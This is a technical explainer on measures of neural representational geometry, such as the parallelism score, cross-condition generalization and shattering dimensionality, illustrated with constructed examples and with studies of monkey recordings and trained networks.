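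Shuffling each neuron separately suits data in which most neurons were recorded at different times. In an artificial network, it would destroy the correlations between neurons and spread the noise over too many dimensions. Cosines between random vectors tend to be smaller in more dimensions, so the range of chance scores would look much too narrow. It is better to shuffle the labels of whole activation vectors.

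The second null model replaces the condition means with random draws from an isotropic normal distribution, rescaled to match the total variance of the original means. It then moves each condition's cloud of trials to its new mean and permutes the neuron labels within the cloud, differently for each condition. This keeps the conditions distinguishable but removes the structure in their arrangement.

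The random-means model is more informative than the shuffle for cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP). In shuffled data, the classifier has nothing to learn, so its accuracy stays close to 50%. With random means, accuracy also averages 50%, but it can be well above or below that in any one arrangement, because the test conditions may lie far to one side of the boundary. Bernardi and colleagues report whichever null model gives the wider range, which was the shuffle for the parallelism score (PS) and the random means for CCGP.

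If a network's condition means vary in only 20 of its 1,000 dimensions, both null models can be too lenient, because random means within those 20 dimensions would produce much larger cosines. Drawing the random means with the same covariance as the real ones corrects for this.

Null models work better with the uncorrected score. Sampling noise pulls this score towards zero but does not make it positive when the true score is zero, as long as the errors are independent. The corrected score is unstable in shuffled data because it divides by lengths that are zero apart from noise. We can use the uncorrected score to test for parallelism and the corrected score to estimate how strong it is.

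### Searches need their own chance level

Bernardi and colleagues report the highest PS over all ways of pairing the conditions, which is above zero on average even for a random code. With four conditions and a random code in N dimensions, the average PS is 0 for a fixed pairing but about 0.4/√N for the better of the two pairings, or 0.01 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.09 for 20.

Choosing the highest-scoring pairing raises chance scores only slightly, but these scores vary so little that the increase matters. If a fixed pairing exceeds a threshold by chance 5% of the time, the better of two pairings exceeds it about 9% of the time, and the best of 24 pairings (for eight conditions) roughly 15% of the time. We must therefore repeat the same search on every shuffled or random data set used to estimate chance. If we also choose the layer with the highest score, we must repeat that choice too.

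Testing many dichotomies is another kind of search. Among 35 dichotomies with no structure, we would expect about one to score more than two standard deviations above the average. Bernardi and colleagues avoided this problem for three variables by choosing them in advance. They also warn against using the other dichotomies as a null distribution, because all 35 scores come from the same representation and are correlated.

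### Comparing with an untrained network

A score can be far above both null models even if training contributed nothing. Suppose that changing a circle into a square changes the input values by the same amount for red and blue objects. The input then has a PS of 1 for shape, and so does the output of any linear layer that doesn't map this difference to zero, even if its weights are random. The nonlinear steps that follow may preserve much of this structure.

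To find out what training adds, we should compare the trained network's score with the scores for the raw inputs and for several copies of the network with different random weights. We should use the same inputs, scaling and choice of pairings for every score.

They also need the correction for noise. Suppose training doubles the length of the shape vectors without changing the angle between them or the noise. With 1,000 neurons and 50 inputs per condition, a true score of 0.6 would be measured as 3/45, or about 0.07, before training and 12/60, or 0.2, afterwards. The uncorrected score would triple even though the directions were no more parallel.

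## Constructed examples on which the measures disagree

If we choose four condition means and the noise ourselves, we can work out every measure exactly and trace each disagreement to its cause. In the examples below, the shape effect is a = (2, 0, 0) unless stated otherwise. The colour effect b and the interaction component d vary:

| Arrangement | b | d | Red square | Blue square | Red circle | Blue circle |
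|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | (2, 2, 0) | (2, −2, 0) | (−2, 2, 0) | (−2, −2, 0) |
| Distorted square | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (2, 2, 1) | (2, −2, −1) | (−2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 1) |
| Tetrahedron | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, −2, −2) | (−2, 2, −2) | (−2, −2, 2) |
| Parallelogram | (2, 2, 0) | 0 | (4, 2, 0) | (0, −2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (−4, −2, 0) |
| Trapezoid | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 2, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (−3, 2, 0) | (−1, −2, 0) |
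| Clusters | (0, 0.1, 0) | 0 | (2, 0.1, 0) | (2, −0.1, 0) | (−2, 0.1, 0) | (−2, −0.1, 0) |

The noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, except in the examples on skewed noise. All accuracies come from one classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant. Its weights are Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the two class averages and Σ is the average covariance within the classes. Its boundary lies halfway between the class averages. When the noise is equal in every direction and the classifier is trained on a single colour, it is the nearest-mean classifier, so the transfer formula applies. CCGP is the average over both training contexts.

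### From a square to a tetrahedron

*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) explains CCGP and SD with two arrangements of red and blue triangles and circles. One is a square, the simplest rectangle, and the other is four random points, represented here by the tetrahedron.

On the square, shape and colour both have a PS of 1, and the cosine between a and b is 0. Decoding and CCGP are both 98%, so accuracy does not drop when a decoder is tested in a new context. Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression fail only on the product dichotomy (red squares and blue circles against the rest). Its two class averages coincide, which leaves Fisher's discriminant with no direction that separates them and an accuracy of 50%. Logistic regression fails because reversing the sign of every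 activation leaves the product labels unchanged, so weights w and −w fit equally well. Because the loss is convex, their average, which is zero, fits at least as well as either. A boundary that cuts off one corner would get about 70% right, but neither method finds one.

The SD of the square is still 82%, because two of the three accuracies it averages are for the named concepts. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* takes this average over colour, stimulus set and their product. The accuracy for the product is also worth reporting separately, because the square and the tetrahedron differ on it.

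Adding d = (0, 0, 2) turns the square into a tetrahedron. Decoding accuracy for the product rises from 50% to 98%, and SD rises with it to 98%. Shape and colour are as easy to decode as before, and a and b are still orthogonal. But PS drops to 0 and CCGP to 50%. Someone who looked only at decoding, SD and the cosine between concepts would conclude that the tetrahedron is at least as good as the square.

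### The same angles at a different distance

PS and CCGP agree on both of these arrangements, but their agreement depends on how far apart the means are. Suppose d is (0, 0, 1.5), between the distorted square and the tetrahedron. Shape then has a PS of 0.28 and a CCGP of 76%. If we multiply all the coordinates by three and keep the noise the same, PS is still 0.28, but CCGP rises to 98%. If we instead shrink the square to a quarter of its size, PS is still 1, but CCGP falls to 69%.

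So the representation with much lower PS can have much better transfer. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* reports a milder disagreement. CCGP mostly followed PS in its simulations, but in several settings a large difference in PS came with little difference in CCGP. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi suggest that the decoding task may be easier when the network has few outputs. Well-separated means would make it easier.

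### Parallel directions with the threshold in the wrong place

The parallelogram has no interaction, so PS is 1 for both concepts. Yet the CCGP of shape is only 51%.

Red squares have a mean of (4, 2, 0) and red circles a mean of (0, 2, 0), so a shape classifier trained on red objects puts its boundary where the first coordinate is 2. The blue means have first coordinates of 0 and −4, so both lie on the circle side. The classifier therefore labels nearly all the blue circles correctly but only 2% of the blue squares. A colour classifier trained on squares has a boundary that passes exactly through the mean of the red circles, so it mislabels half of them and its accuracy on circles is 75%.

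The tetrahedron has almost the same CCGP for shape, but for a different reason. There, the classifier gets half of each class right and cannot tell blue squares from blue circles at all. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) distinguishes the two cases because it does not depend on the classifier's threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen square higher than a randomly chosen circle. For blue objects, it is 50% on the tetrahedron and 99.8% on the parallelogram.

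The strength of the other concept matters as well. With b = (1, 1, 0), the CCGP of shape was 75%. Doubling b leaves PS at 1 and the cosine between a and b at 0.71, but it moves the blue means twice as far along the shape direction. Johnston and colleagues derive a formula for the transfer error that doesn't contain this strength at all. In their notation it is

error = Φ( −½ d_L² / (σ √(d_L² + d_N²)) )

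where d_L is the distance due to the concept itself and d_N the distance due to the nonlinear part of the code. (They also add the uncertainty of the estimated means to d_N.) The strength of the concept we transfer across drops out because they assume that the different parts of the code are orthogonal. That is reasonable for random directions in a large population of neurons, but the formula would badly underestimate the error here. With d_N = 0 and d_L = 4, it predicts 2% instead of 49%.

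### One direction with unequal lengths

In the trapezoid, the shape vector is three times as long for red objects as for blue ones, as in an earlier example with the same a and d. PS for shape is 1, and transfer accuracy is again 84% from red to blue and 99.9% from blue to red.

A classifier trained on blue objects also gets 84% of blue objects right, because blue squares and circles are close together, so the 84% in transfer does not reflect a loss. The right baseline for transfer accuracy is therefore decoding accuracy *within the test context*, and compared with that, the shape classifier loses no accuracy in either direction. Ordinary decoding over both colours is a poor baseline here, because its 92% is an average of easy red objects and hard blue ones.

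Bernardi and colleagues point out that the other concept has a low PS in such a trapezoid. Here, colour has a PS of 0.6, the same as in the distorted square, but its CCGP is 66%, compared with 91% there. The colour vector for squares, (2, 4, 0), is tilted towards the shape direction because d lies along a. From squares to circles, the activations shift by −4 along the first coordinate, and the colour classifier treats part of this shift as a change from red to blue. It classifies only 33% of the red circles correctly, but 99.9% of the blue ones. In the distorted square, d is at right angles to a, so there is no such shift.

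The cosine between a and b is 0 in both arrangements, so it does not distinguish them. The threshold depends on the angle between a and the colour vector the classifier learned from, which is 2(b + d) for squares.

### One strong concept and one weak one

In the clusters, squares and circles lie far apart, while colour hardly changes the activations. Shape has a PS of 1, and its CCGP and decoding accuracy are both 98%. Bernardi and colleagues count this as an abstract representation of shape, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether shape and colour are separate.

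If b changes from (0, 0.1, 0) to (0.1, 0, 0), colour lies entirely along the shape direction, and the cosine between the concepts rises from 0 to 1. The CCGP of shape only falls from 97.7% to 97.5%, because a shift of 0.2 along the shape axis has little effect when the means are 4 apart.

Colour has a PS of 1 in both versions, but only because we know the means exactly. With 50 inputs per condition, the errors in each colour vector would be larger than the vector itself, and the measured PS would average roughly 0.2. The low decoding accuracy for colour (54% and 51%) is a sign that a PS estimated from samples would be unreliable. SD is 67% and 66%, which is near the minimum for four conditions when one concept is easy to decode.

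### The same means with skewed noise

Since PS ignores the noise, CCGP can fall while PS stays the same.

The next example uses the square again, but the noise in the first two neurons now has a correlation of 0.8. When the first neuron is too high by chance, the second usually is too. A classifier that learns shape from red objects can cancel much of this noise by subtracting 0.8 times the second neuron from the first, which makes its weights proportional to (1, −0.8, 0). Its accuracy on red objects rises from 98% to over 99.9%.

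However, the second neuron also depends on colour. Its mean is lower by 4 for blue objects, which adds 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 to the weighted sum. This raises the blue circles' mean score relative to the boundary from −2 to 1.2, so the classifier calls nearly all of them squares. Its accuracy on blue objects is 51%. A difference-of-means probe, with weights (1, 0, 0), would get 98% in both colours.

The result resembles that of the parallelogram because whitening the activations, which makes the noise equal in every direction, turns the square into a parallelogram in which a and b have a cosine of −0.8. PS stays at 1, as it does under any invertible linear map.

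When the concepts interact, skewed noise can also make a classifier learn a poor direction, as it did when the first neuron had a standard deviation of 2. If we raise that standard deviation to 3 in the distorted square, a shape classifier trained on red objects has weights (0.22, 0, 1). Its accuracy is 89% on red objects and 32% on blue ones, although shape still has a PS of 0.6.

*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* interprets a CCGP below 0.5 as a sign of an inverted decoding axis. The classifier's axis is also inverted in this example, but the shape vectors are only 53 degrees apart. We should therefore check the sign of PS as well as CCGP before concluding that a brain area or a network reverses a concept.

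### Comparing the classifiers' weights

The cosine between the weights of two classifiers, one trained in each context, can be just as misleading. In the distorted square with a standard deviation of 2 in the first neuron, the weights are (0.5, 0, 1) for red and (0.5, 0, −1) for blue. Their cosine is −0.6 and PS is 0.6, but transfer accuracy is 50%, so neither value matches it.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, recommend weighting the cosine by the covariance M of the test data:

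uᵀMw / √[(uᵀMu)(wᵀMw)]

In our example, this gives 0, which matches the chance-level transfer. The formula uses M rather than its inverse because it compares weights, which must shrink where activations are stretched.

Ying and colleagues tested this with probes for truthfulness, gender and other text properties, using 24 datasets and three language models. They fitted a line predicting a transferred probe's AUROC on new data from its similarity to a probe trained on that data. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variance in every setting, while the ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72%. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) attributes this difference to weights that hardly affected the output but still counted in the ordinary cosine. The activations in that study had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly in fewer than 100, so there were thousands of such weights.

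The method needs labelled data from the new context, and the variance explained fell to 79% for difference-of-means probes. A more important limit for our examples is that AUROC does not depend on the threshold. In the parallelogram and in the square with correlated noise, the red and blue classifiers have the same direction, so their similarity is 1 with any weighting, even though accuracy is 51%.

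### All arrangements side by side

Where a cell has two values, the first is for shape and the second for colour.

| Arrangement | PS | CCGP | Decoding | SD | Cosine between a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 / 1 | 98% / 98% | 98% / 98% | 82% | 0 |
| Distorted square | 0.6 / 0.6 | 91% / 91% | 98% / 98% | 93% | 0 |
| Tetrahedron | 0 / 0 | 50% / 50% | 98% / 98% | 98% | 0 |
| Parallelogram | 1 / 1 | 51% / 75% | 93% / 99% | 81% | 0.71 |
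| Trapezoid | 1 / 0.6 | 92% / 66% | 92% / 98% | 83% | 0 |
| Clusters, b = (0, 0.1, 0) | 1 / 1 | 98% / 54% | 98% / 54% | 67% | 0 |
| Clusters, b = (0.1, 0, 0) | 1 / 1 | 98% / 50% | 98% / 51% | 66% | 1 |
| Square, noise correlated at 0.8 | 1 / 1 | 51% / 51% | 98% / 98% | 82% | 0 |
| Distorted square, first neuron noisy (3) | 0.6 / 0.6 | 32% / 91% | 75% / 98% | 86% | 0 |

Rotating the activations and their noise together would leave every entry unchanged, unlike the scores of single-neuron metrics. Several plausible inferences fail:

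| Inference | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Decoding and SD are high, so the concept keeps its direction | Tetrahedron |
| PS is 1, so a classifier will transfer | Parallelogram |
| PS is 1, so there is no interaction | Trapezoid (shape) |
| PS is low, so transfer will be poor | PS of 0.28 with widely separated means |
| The concepts' average directions are orthogonal, so both will transfer | Tetrahedron |
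| CCGP is high for one concept, so it is separate from the other | Clusters with b = (0.1, 0, 0) |
| CCGP is at chance, so the direction does not carry over | Parallelogram (shape) |
| CCGP is below chance, so PS is negative | Distorted square with a noisy neuron |

If PS is 1, any weights that give red squares a higher average score than red circles also give blue squares a higher average score than blue circles, whatever the noise. A linear classifier that separates red squares from red circles can therefore fail on blue objects only if its threshold is wrong for them or if their scores are too close together relative to the noise.

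Suppose both concepts have a PS of 1, a and b are orthogonal, and the noise is equal in every direction. Then the means form a rectangle, CCGP equals ordinary decoding, and no flat boundary can separate the means of the product dichotomy. If a flat boundary can separate those means, d is not zero and the two PS values cannot both be 1.

Bernardi and colleagues also state that ordinary decoding is always at least as accurate as CCGP. For two equally common contexts, we can prove this if each classifier is the most accurate linear one for its training data:

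1. Let R be the best classifier for red objects and B the best for blue ones. R is at least as accurate as B on red objects, and B is at least as accurate as R on blue objects.
2. CCGP averages the accuracy of R on blue and of B on red. It therefore cannot exceed the average of all four accuracies.
3. Either R or B has an overall accuracy at least as high as that four-way average, and the best classifier for all objects does at least as well.

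The proof requires averaging over both directions of transfer, because transfer in a single direction can be more accurate than ordinary decoding. In the trapezoid, transfer of shape from blue to red reaches 99.9%, compared with 92% for ordinary decoding.

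## Measurements in small networks and brain recordings

Bernardi and colleagues found concepts in the brain that were easy to decode but lacked a consistent direction, as in the constructed examples. They recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys and computed ordinary decoding accuracy, CCGP (accuracy on conditions withheld from the classifier) and PS (the parallelism score).

The monkeys saw four images in two contexts, which switched without warning after 50 to 70 trials. Three of the 35 balanced dichotomies of these eight conditions correspond to context, action (releasing a button or continuing to hold it) and value (whether a correct response earned a drink).

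### Decodable but not consistent

Bernardi and colleagues analysed two 900-millisecond periods. The earlier one ended before the neurons could respond to the new image, so its conditions are those of the previous trial. The later one covered the response to the image.

| Area | Neurons | SD before image | CCGP above chance before | SD after image | CCGP above chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
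| Hippocampus | 629 | 0.70 | context, value | 0.88 | context, value, action |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 414 | 0.75 | context, value, action | 0.89 | value, action |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 335 | 0.74 | context, value, action | 0.88 | value, action, context (barely) |

Classifiers could decode nearly all 35 dichotomies in every area, so successful decoding is weak evidence of which variables organise the activity. Only a few dichotomies had high CCGP, and PS mostly gave the same result. Before the image appeared, the variables with high CCGP also had the highest PS. In the hippocampus, a classifier could decode the previous action, but neither CCGP nor PS for that variable was above chance.

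The contrast is clearest for context. Classifiers decoded context with about 90% accuracy both in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after the image appeared and in the anterior cingulate cortex before it appeared, but CCGP was at chance in the prefrontal cortex and about 80% in the cingulate cortex.

The response to the image itself may contribute to this loss of consistency. The correct action for every image reverses with the context, so a neuron that distinguishes images by their correct action in one context ("release" or "hold") encodes the product of context and action. In the decomposition, such a response is an interaction component, which makes the context vectors less consistent with one another.

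SD values of 0.70 to 0.75 are hard to judge by themselves, because a noiseless code for a single concept reaches 0.63. Bernardi and colleagues therefore simulated codes without interactions, in which the eight condition means form a box. They chose the lengths of its sides to reproduce the measured CCGP of context, value and action. In all 100 simulations for each area, SD was lower than in the recordings. The recorded codes must contain interactions, as the distorted square does, but not enough to prevent transfer.

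### Correct trials and errors

Bernardi and colleagues also asked whether the geometry before the image predicts mistakes. They compared correct trials with errors, using 180 neurons per area:

| Area | Drop in CCGP for context on errors | Drop in decoding accuracy for context on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.107 ± 0.038 | 0.069 ± 0.108 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.069 ± 0.030 | 0.063 ± 0.090 |
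| Anterior cingulate cortex | 0.065 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.098 |

The drop in CCGP was statistically significant in all three areas, while the drop in decoding accuracy was not significant in any. This is evidence that CCGP is related to performance, but much weaker evidence that CCGP is more closely related to performance than decoding accuracy is. In the two prefrontal areas, the estimated drops are almost equal, and their significance differs mainly because the uncertainty for decoding accuracy is about three times as large.

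### Differences between animals

Two animals can perform a task equally well with different neural geometries. Fascianelli and colleagues studied two monkeys that had to look at one of two targets. A visual cue indicated whether to stay with the target chosen on the previous trial or shift to the other one. One rectangle and one square meant "stay", and a different rectangle and square meant "shift", so the cue's shape was irrelevant.

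During the last 300 milliseconds of the cue, shape had the highest CCGP in Monkey 1. The rule (stay or shift) could be decoded in that monkey, but its CCGP was at chance. In Monkey 2, the rule had the highest decoding accuracy and the highest CCGP, while both measures were at chance for shape. Decoding and CCGP therefore disagreed only for the rule in Monkey 1. SD was higher in Monkey 1 than in Monkey 2.

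These results led the researchers to look at the reaction times again. Monkey 1 responded at different speeds to rectangles and squares, and Monkey 2 at different speeds to "stay" and "shift". The differences were small, but in each monkey they occurred for the variable with high CCGP.

Fascianelli and colleagues could still decode the cue's shape from Monkey 2's activity within each rule, after projecting the data onto three dimensions to reduce noise. A small shape effect combined with a larger interaction between shape and rule would produce this pattern. PS would then be negative, but they did not measure it.

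Two animals are too few to show where such a difference comes from, so Fascianelli and colleagues trained 80 recurrent networks on the task until each got at least 90% of trials right. Networks that needed less training tended to encode shape more strongly relative to the rule. The correlation with the number of training trials was −0.52 for the difference in decoding accuracy and −0.48 for the difference in CCGP. The two measures also had similar correlations with the pattern of reaction times (0.35 and 0.39), so decoding alone would have led to the same conclusion in these networks.

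### Stages of learning

The measures diverged more clearly in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, which followed two monkeys from their first session with a new task. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape, and were rewarded when blue was paired with square or green with diamond. The reward was thus the product of the two concepts.

Over four stages of learning, decoding of colour and shape became worse, decoding of their product stayed about the same, and SD fell. Decoding of the product also transferred better between conditions. This improvement is ambiguous by itself, because the product also predicted whether the monkey would get a drink, and the neurons may just have encoded that expectation.

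A second experiment avoided the problem by adding pink and khaki, which followed the same two rules as blue and green. The researchers measured activity before the shape appeared, when the monkey could know which shape would be rewarded but not whether a reward was coming. They tested whether a classifier that learned the colours' meaning from the old pair worked on the new pair, and the reverse:

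| Measure for the colours' meaning | Change from first to last stage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | no significant change |
| Transfer between colour pairs | rose to about the level of ordinary decoding |
| Correlation of neurons' preferences between colour pairs | from −0.15 to 0.37 |
| SD (average over meaning, colour pair and their product) | fell |

The correlation in the third row is close to a parallelism score, because each neuron's preference is one coordinate of a difference vector, and a correlation is the cosine between two vectors after subtracting each one's average coordinate. So PS and CCGP rose together, while SD fell and decoding stayed about the same. The same changes occur when a tetrahedron flattens into a square. But the researchers moved the electrodes between sessions, so comparisons between stages use different samples of neurons rather than the same neurons over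 time.

### Differences between brain areas

Yang and colleagues reanalysed public recordings from the monkey visual areas V4 and IT. They used pictures of boats, tables, fruits and animals, which combine two concepts, being natural (fruits and animals) and having limbs (tables and animals). To compare the areas fairly, they used 88 recording sites from each.

PS was 0.68 higher in IT than in V4 for both concepts. Classifiers also transferred better in IT, with an accuracy of 60% for limbs and 66% for naturalness, compared with 37% and 39% in V4. More noise in V4 could have lowered its PS, but noise alone would pull transfer accuracy towards 50%, not below it. The V4 results therefore suggest that its concept directions partly reverse between contexts. Transfer was modest even in IT, so the large gap in PS reflects poor transfer in V4 as much as good transfer in IT.

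### A network trained on digits

Researchers can choose which concepts an artificial network learns. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. They then applied their measures to the second hidden layer, treating each digit as a condition.

A linear classifier could decode all 35 dichotomies of the digits almost perfectly, and SD was 0.96. But only parity and magnitude, the two dichotomies the network had learned to report, had CCGP significantly above chance, and they also had the highest PS. Either measure could therefore be used to identify the training task, whereas decoding accuracy could not.

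The high SD also tells us something that PS and CCGP do not. Suppose that the network had kept only parity and magnitude. The digits 1 and 3, both odd and small, would then share one point, as would 2 and 4, 5 and 7, and 6 and 8. With the four points at the corners of a square and no noise, we can count the dichotomies:

- Two, parity and magnitude, would be perfectly decodable.
- One, their product, would allow at most 75%.
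- Twenty-four would split two of the pairs and allow 75%.
- Eight would split all four pairs and allow only 50%.

If the network did not distinguish digits with the same parity and magnitude, SD would be about 0.71. The measured SD was 0.96, so the network did distinguish them. These differences were large enough for a classifier to use but did not prevent parity and magnitude from transferring.

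### Why tanh and ReLU networks differ

The result of training also depends on the *activation function*, which turns the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs into its output. A *ReLU* neuron outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. A *tanh* neuron's output levels off at −1 for very negative sums and at 1 for very positive ones.

*Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* compares decoding, PS and CCGP in tanh and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The inputs formed four randomly placed clusters, and the networks learned to separate two of them from the other two. Decoding of the trained label improved during training in both kinds of network, so it missed a difference that PS and CCGP both showed. PS and CCGP for this label became high in the tanh networks, while the ReLU networks kept more of the arrangement of the inputs.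 Decoding of the groupings that the networks had not learned changed in the opposite direction, becoming worse in the tanh networks and better in the ReLU networks.

This happens because each input changes a neuron's weights in proportion to the slope of its activation function for that input. For a ReLU neuron, the slope is zero when its output is zero, so a neuron that happens to respond only to red squares learns only from red squares and becomes more specialised. For a tanh neuron, the slope is small when its response is strong, so it learns most from inputs that it responds to weakly. This evens out its responses to inputs with the same label.

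A specialised ReLU neuron adds an interaction. If the weighted sum is s + c, where s is shape and c is colour, the neuron outputs 2 for red squares and 0 for everything else, which is

½(1 + s + c + s·c)

The product of the two concepts has the same weight as each concept alone. In a layer of four such neurons, one for each condition, the condition means form a tetrahedron and PS is 0. A tanh neuron with the same weighted sum outputs some value t for red squares, −t for blue circles and 0 for the other two conditions. Its output equals (t/2)(s + c), which has no interaction term.

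The algebra is only part of the explanation. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi also tried a ReLU that levels off at 1. When its weighted input is s + c, its output contains the same interaction as an ordinary ReLU's, but networks that used it behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting the ReLU to make it linear around zero had a much smaller effect. So the main factor seems to be whether the function levels off at both ends, because this determines which kinds of neurons training produces.

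The inputs also affect the learned representation. If the label is the product of two concepts that form a square in the input, one hidden layer cannot give it a consistent direction, and PS and CCGP were low for both activation functions. As the researchers made the label easier to separate in the input, the tanh networks soon switched to a code organised by the label, while the ReLU networks changed gradually. Adding noise to the training inputs made the tanh networks switch abruptly back to preserving the input geometry.

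The same difference between activation functions appeared in convolutional networks for photographs, although its size varied. The researchers merged the ten classes of each image dataset into five labels of two classes each to compute PS and CCGP for these networks.

### When the best solution has a PS of 1

Wang and colleagues prove that some networks must have a PS of exactly 1 once training has found the best possible weights. Their main result applies to a ReLU network with one hidden layer and makes these assumptions:

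- The network learns to output every binary concept, and all combinations are equally common.
- Training minimises the squared error plus a small penalty on the squared weights.
- The hidden layer has at least two neurons per concept.
- The inputs are *whitened* (all conditions at right angles to one another) or vary at least as much along the directions of the concepts as along those of their interactions.

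The argument requires the weight penalty. Wang and colleagues rewrite the loss in terms of each neuron's responses to all the training inputs, instead of its weights. They allow any distribution of such neurons, which makes the problem convex, so any solution that satisfies the conditions for a minimum is a global minimum. All the solutions give the same dot products between inputs, and these describe a cube (or a square, for two concepts).

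This is consistent with the interaction in the ReLU neuron above, because each neuron in the best solution responds to only one concept. For example, a ReLU neuron with a weighted sum of 1 + s outputs 2 for squares and 0 for circles, whatever their colour. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi also trained networks on two labels, but found less consistent directions with ReLU than with tanh. They had fixed the output weights in advance, though, and half of the hidden neurons had to contribute to both labels. In the ReLU networks, each of these neurons came to respond mainly to one of the four input clusters.

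The proof also covers tanh and several other activation functions in the limit of very wide layers. PS is again 1 in these cases, but a tanh neuron can respond to any mixture of the concepts. The ReLU and tanh solutions have the same population geometry, but D, the disentanglement score of DCI, would be 1 for the ReLU solution, where each neuron responds to one concept, and could be near zero for the tanh solution. MIG would be 0 even for the ReLU solution, because at least two neurons carry full information about each concept. CCGP would be perfect for both solutions, because the directions are orthogonal and all inputs of one condition map to the same point.

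Bernardi and colleagues' digit network had not reached such a minimum. In the best solution, the digits 1 and 3 would coincide, and SD would be about 0.71 instead of 0.96. For deep networks, Wang and colleagues show only that a solution with a PS of 1 is a local minimum, so training might reach a better solution with a different geometry.

### Scores that rise, fall and settle below 1

Yang and colleagues work out what PS is during training, and what happens if the targets themselves contain an interaction, for linear networks with two concepts. Neither follows from the best solution alone. They assume that the effects and the interaction are at right angles to one another, and that the output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer.

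Let λ be the squared length of one component in the hidden layer, such as the shape effect or the interaction, up to a constant factor. Let x and y be the corresponding values in the inputs and the targets. Then

dλ/dt = 2γλxy / (1 + γλ)²

where γ is larger when the penalty on the output weights is smaller. At first, λ is small and grows exponentially at the rate 2γxy. If xy is larger for the shape effect than for the interaction, shape quickly pulls ahead and PS rises towards 1. Later, when γλ is large, the equation becomes approximately dλ/dt = 2xy/(γλ), so λ² grows in proportion to xy. The interaction now catches up, until the ratio of the two λ's depends only on the data. If v is the squared length of the interaction divided by that of the shape effect, then

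final PS = [1 − √(v_input · v_target)] / [1 + √(v_input · v_target)]

The final score is 1 if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, as in ordinary classification with a separate label for each concept. If the inputs form a tetrahedron (v = 1) and the targets contain a weak interaction (v = 0.04), the hidden layer ends with a PS of 0.67, even though the targets alone have a PS of 0.92.

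More layers bring the result closer to the targets. With L hidden layers, the final v in the last one is

v_input^(1/(L+1)) · v_target^(L/(L+1))

In the same example, PS is 0.84 with three hidden layers and 0.89 with seven.

The smaller the initial weights, the closer PS gets to 1 and the longer it stays there before falling. When the initial weights are very small, PS can seem to have settled at 1 even though its final value is much lower. The PS of a trained network therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

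Yang and colleagues checked these predictions on rendered images from the 3dshapes dataset, using red and blue cubes and spheres whose size, orientation and background varied. In a small convolutional network, PS changed direction during training and levelled off well below 1. This was partly because the researchers had built an interaction (v = 0.125) into the targets, so even a perfect copy of them would have had a PS of only 0.78.

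Further experiments used small *residual networks*, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. PS reached a higher maximum when the initial weights were smaller. The final PS was higher in networks with more blocks, and it rose from block to block within an eight-block network. These results match the linear theory, even though the networks were nonlinear. Yang and colleagues report only PS for these image networks, so we don't know whether CCGP also rose and fell.

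### What the nonlinear step does to PS

Yang and colleagues prove that applying a ReLU in very wide layers cannot move PS further from zero, assuming that the neurons' weighted sums are normally distributed across neurons. The same result holds for the error function, which is similar in shape to tanh.

The loss can be large. Suppose that the weighted sums encode shape and colour equally strongly and without an interaction, so that PS is 1. For a ReLU neuron, the average product of the outputs for two conditions, relative to that for a condition with itself, is then

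- 1/π ≈ 0.32 if the conditions share one concept
- 0 if they share neither.

Sharing a shape therefore raises the dot product by 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 when the colours match and by 0.32 when they differ. PS is the ratio of the second increase to the first, 0.32/0.68 = 0.47. With the error function, the dot product is 0 for conditions that share one concept and −1 for those that share neither, so PS stays at 1.

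Wang and colleagues' ReLU networks avoid this loss because their neurons are specialised, which keeps the weighted sums from following a normal distribution. Yang and colleagues find that, when the targets have no interaction and the concepts are equally strong, PS before the ReLU ends at 1 only if the interaction in the inputs is no longer than the effects. For two concepts, Wang and colleagues place the same condition on the inputs. If the interaction in the inputs is much stronger, PS approaches −1, whereas in a linear network it would still end at 1.

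### Continuous properties and transfer to a missing quadrant

Some studies test for the same structure without computing PS. In *Disentangling representations through multi-task learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025) trained networks on properties that vary continuously. Each input was a noisy, nonlinearly transformed sequence of observations of a point in the plane. For each of several lines, the network had to output which side the point was on.

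Their main measure is a version of CCGP for continuous values. They fitted a linear decoder to predict the point's two coordinates from the network's activity, using only points from three quadrants, and tested it on the fourth. For recurrent networks, the decoder explained 96% of the variance in the fourth quadrant, compared with 97% when it was trained on all four (medians over five networks).

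They also measured the angle between the decoders for the two coordinates. In recurrent networks, it approached 90 degrees only when there were many more lines than coordinates. In transformers based on GPT-2, two lines were enough. Transfer was better when the angle was closer to 90 degrees. We would expect this because Uselis and colleagues proved that a demanding kind of transfer, from three conditions to the fourth, requires orthogonal directions.

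Vafidis and colleagues also explain why many classification tasks produce such a code. If the observations are noisy, the best answer to each question is a probability that depends on how far the point is from the line. The distances from enough lines determine the point's position. Without noise, the answers would all be 0 or 1, and the distances could not be recovered from them.

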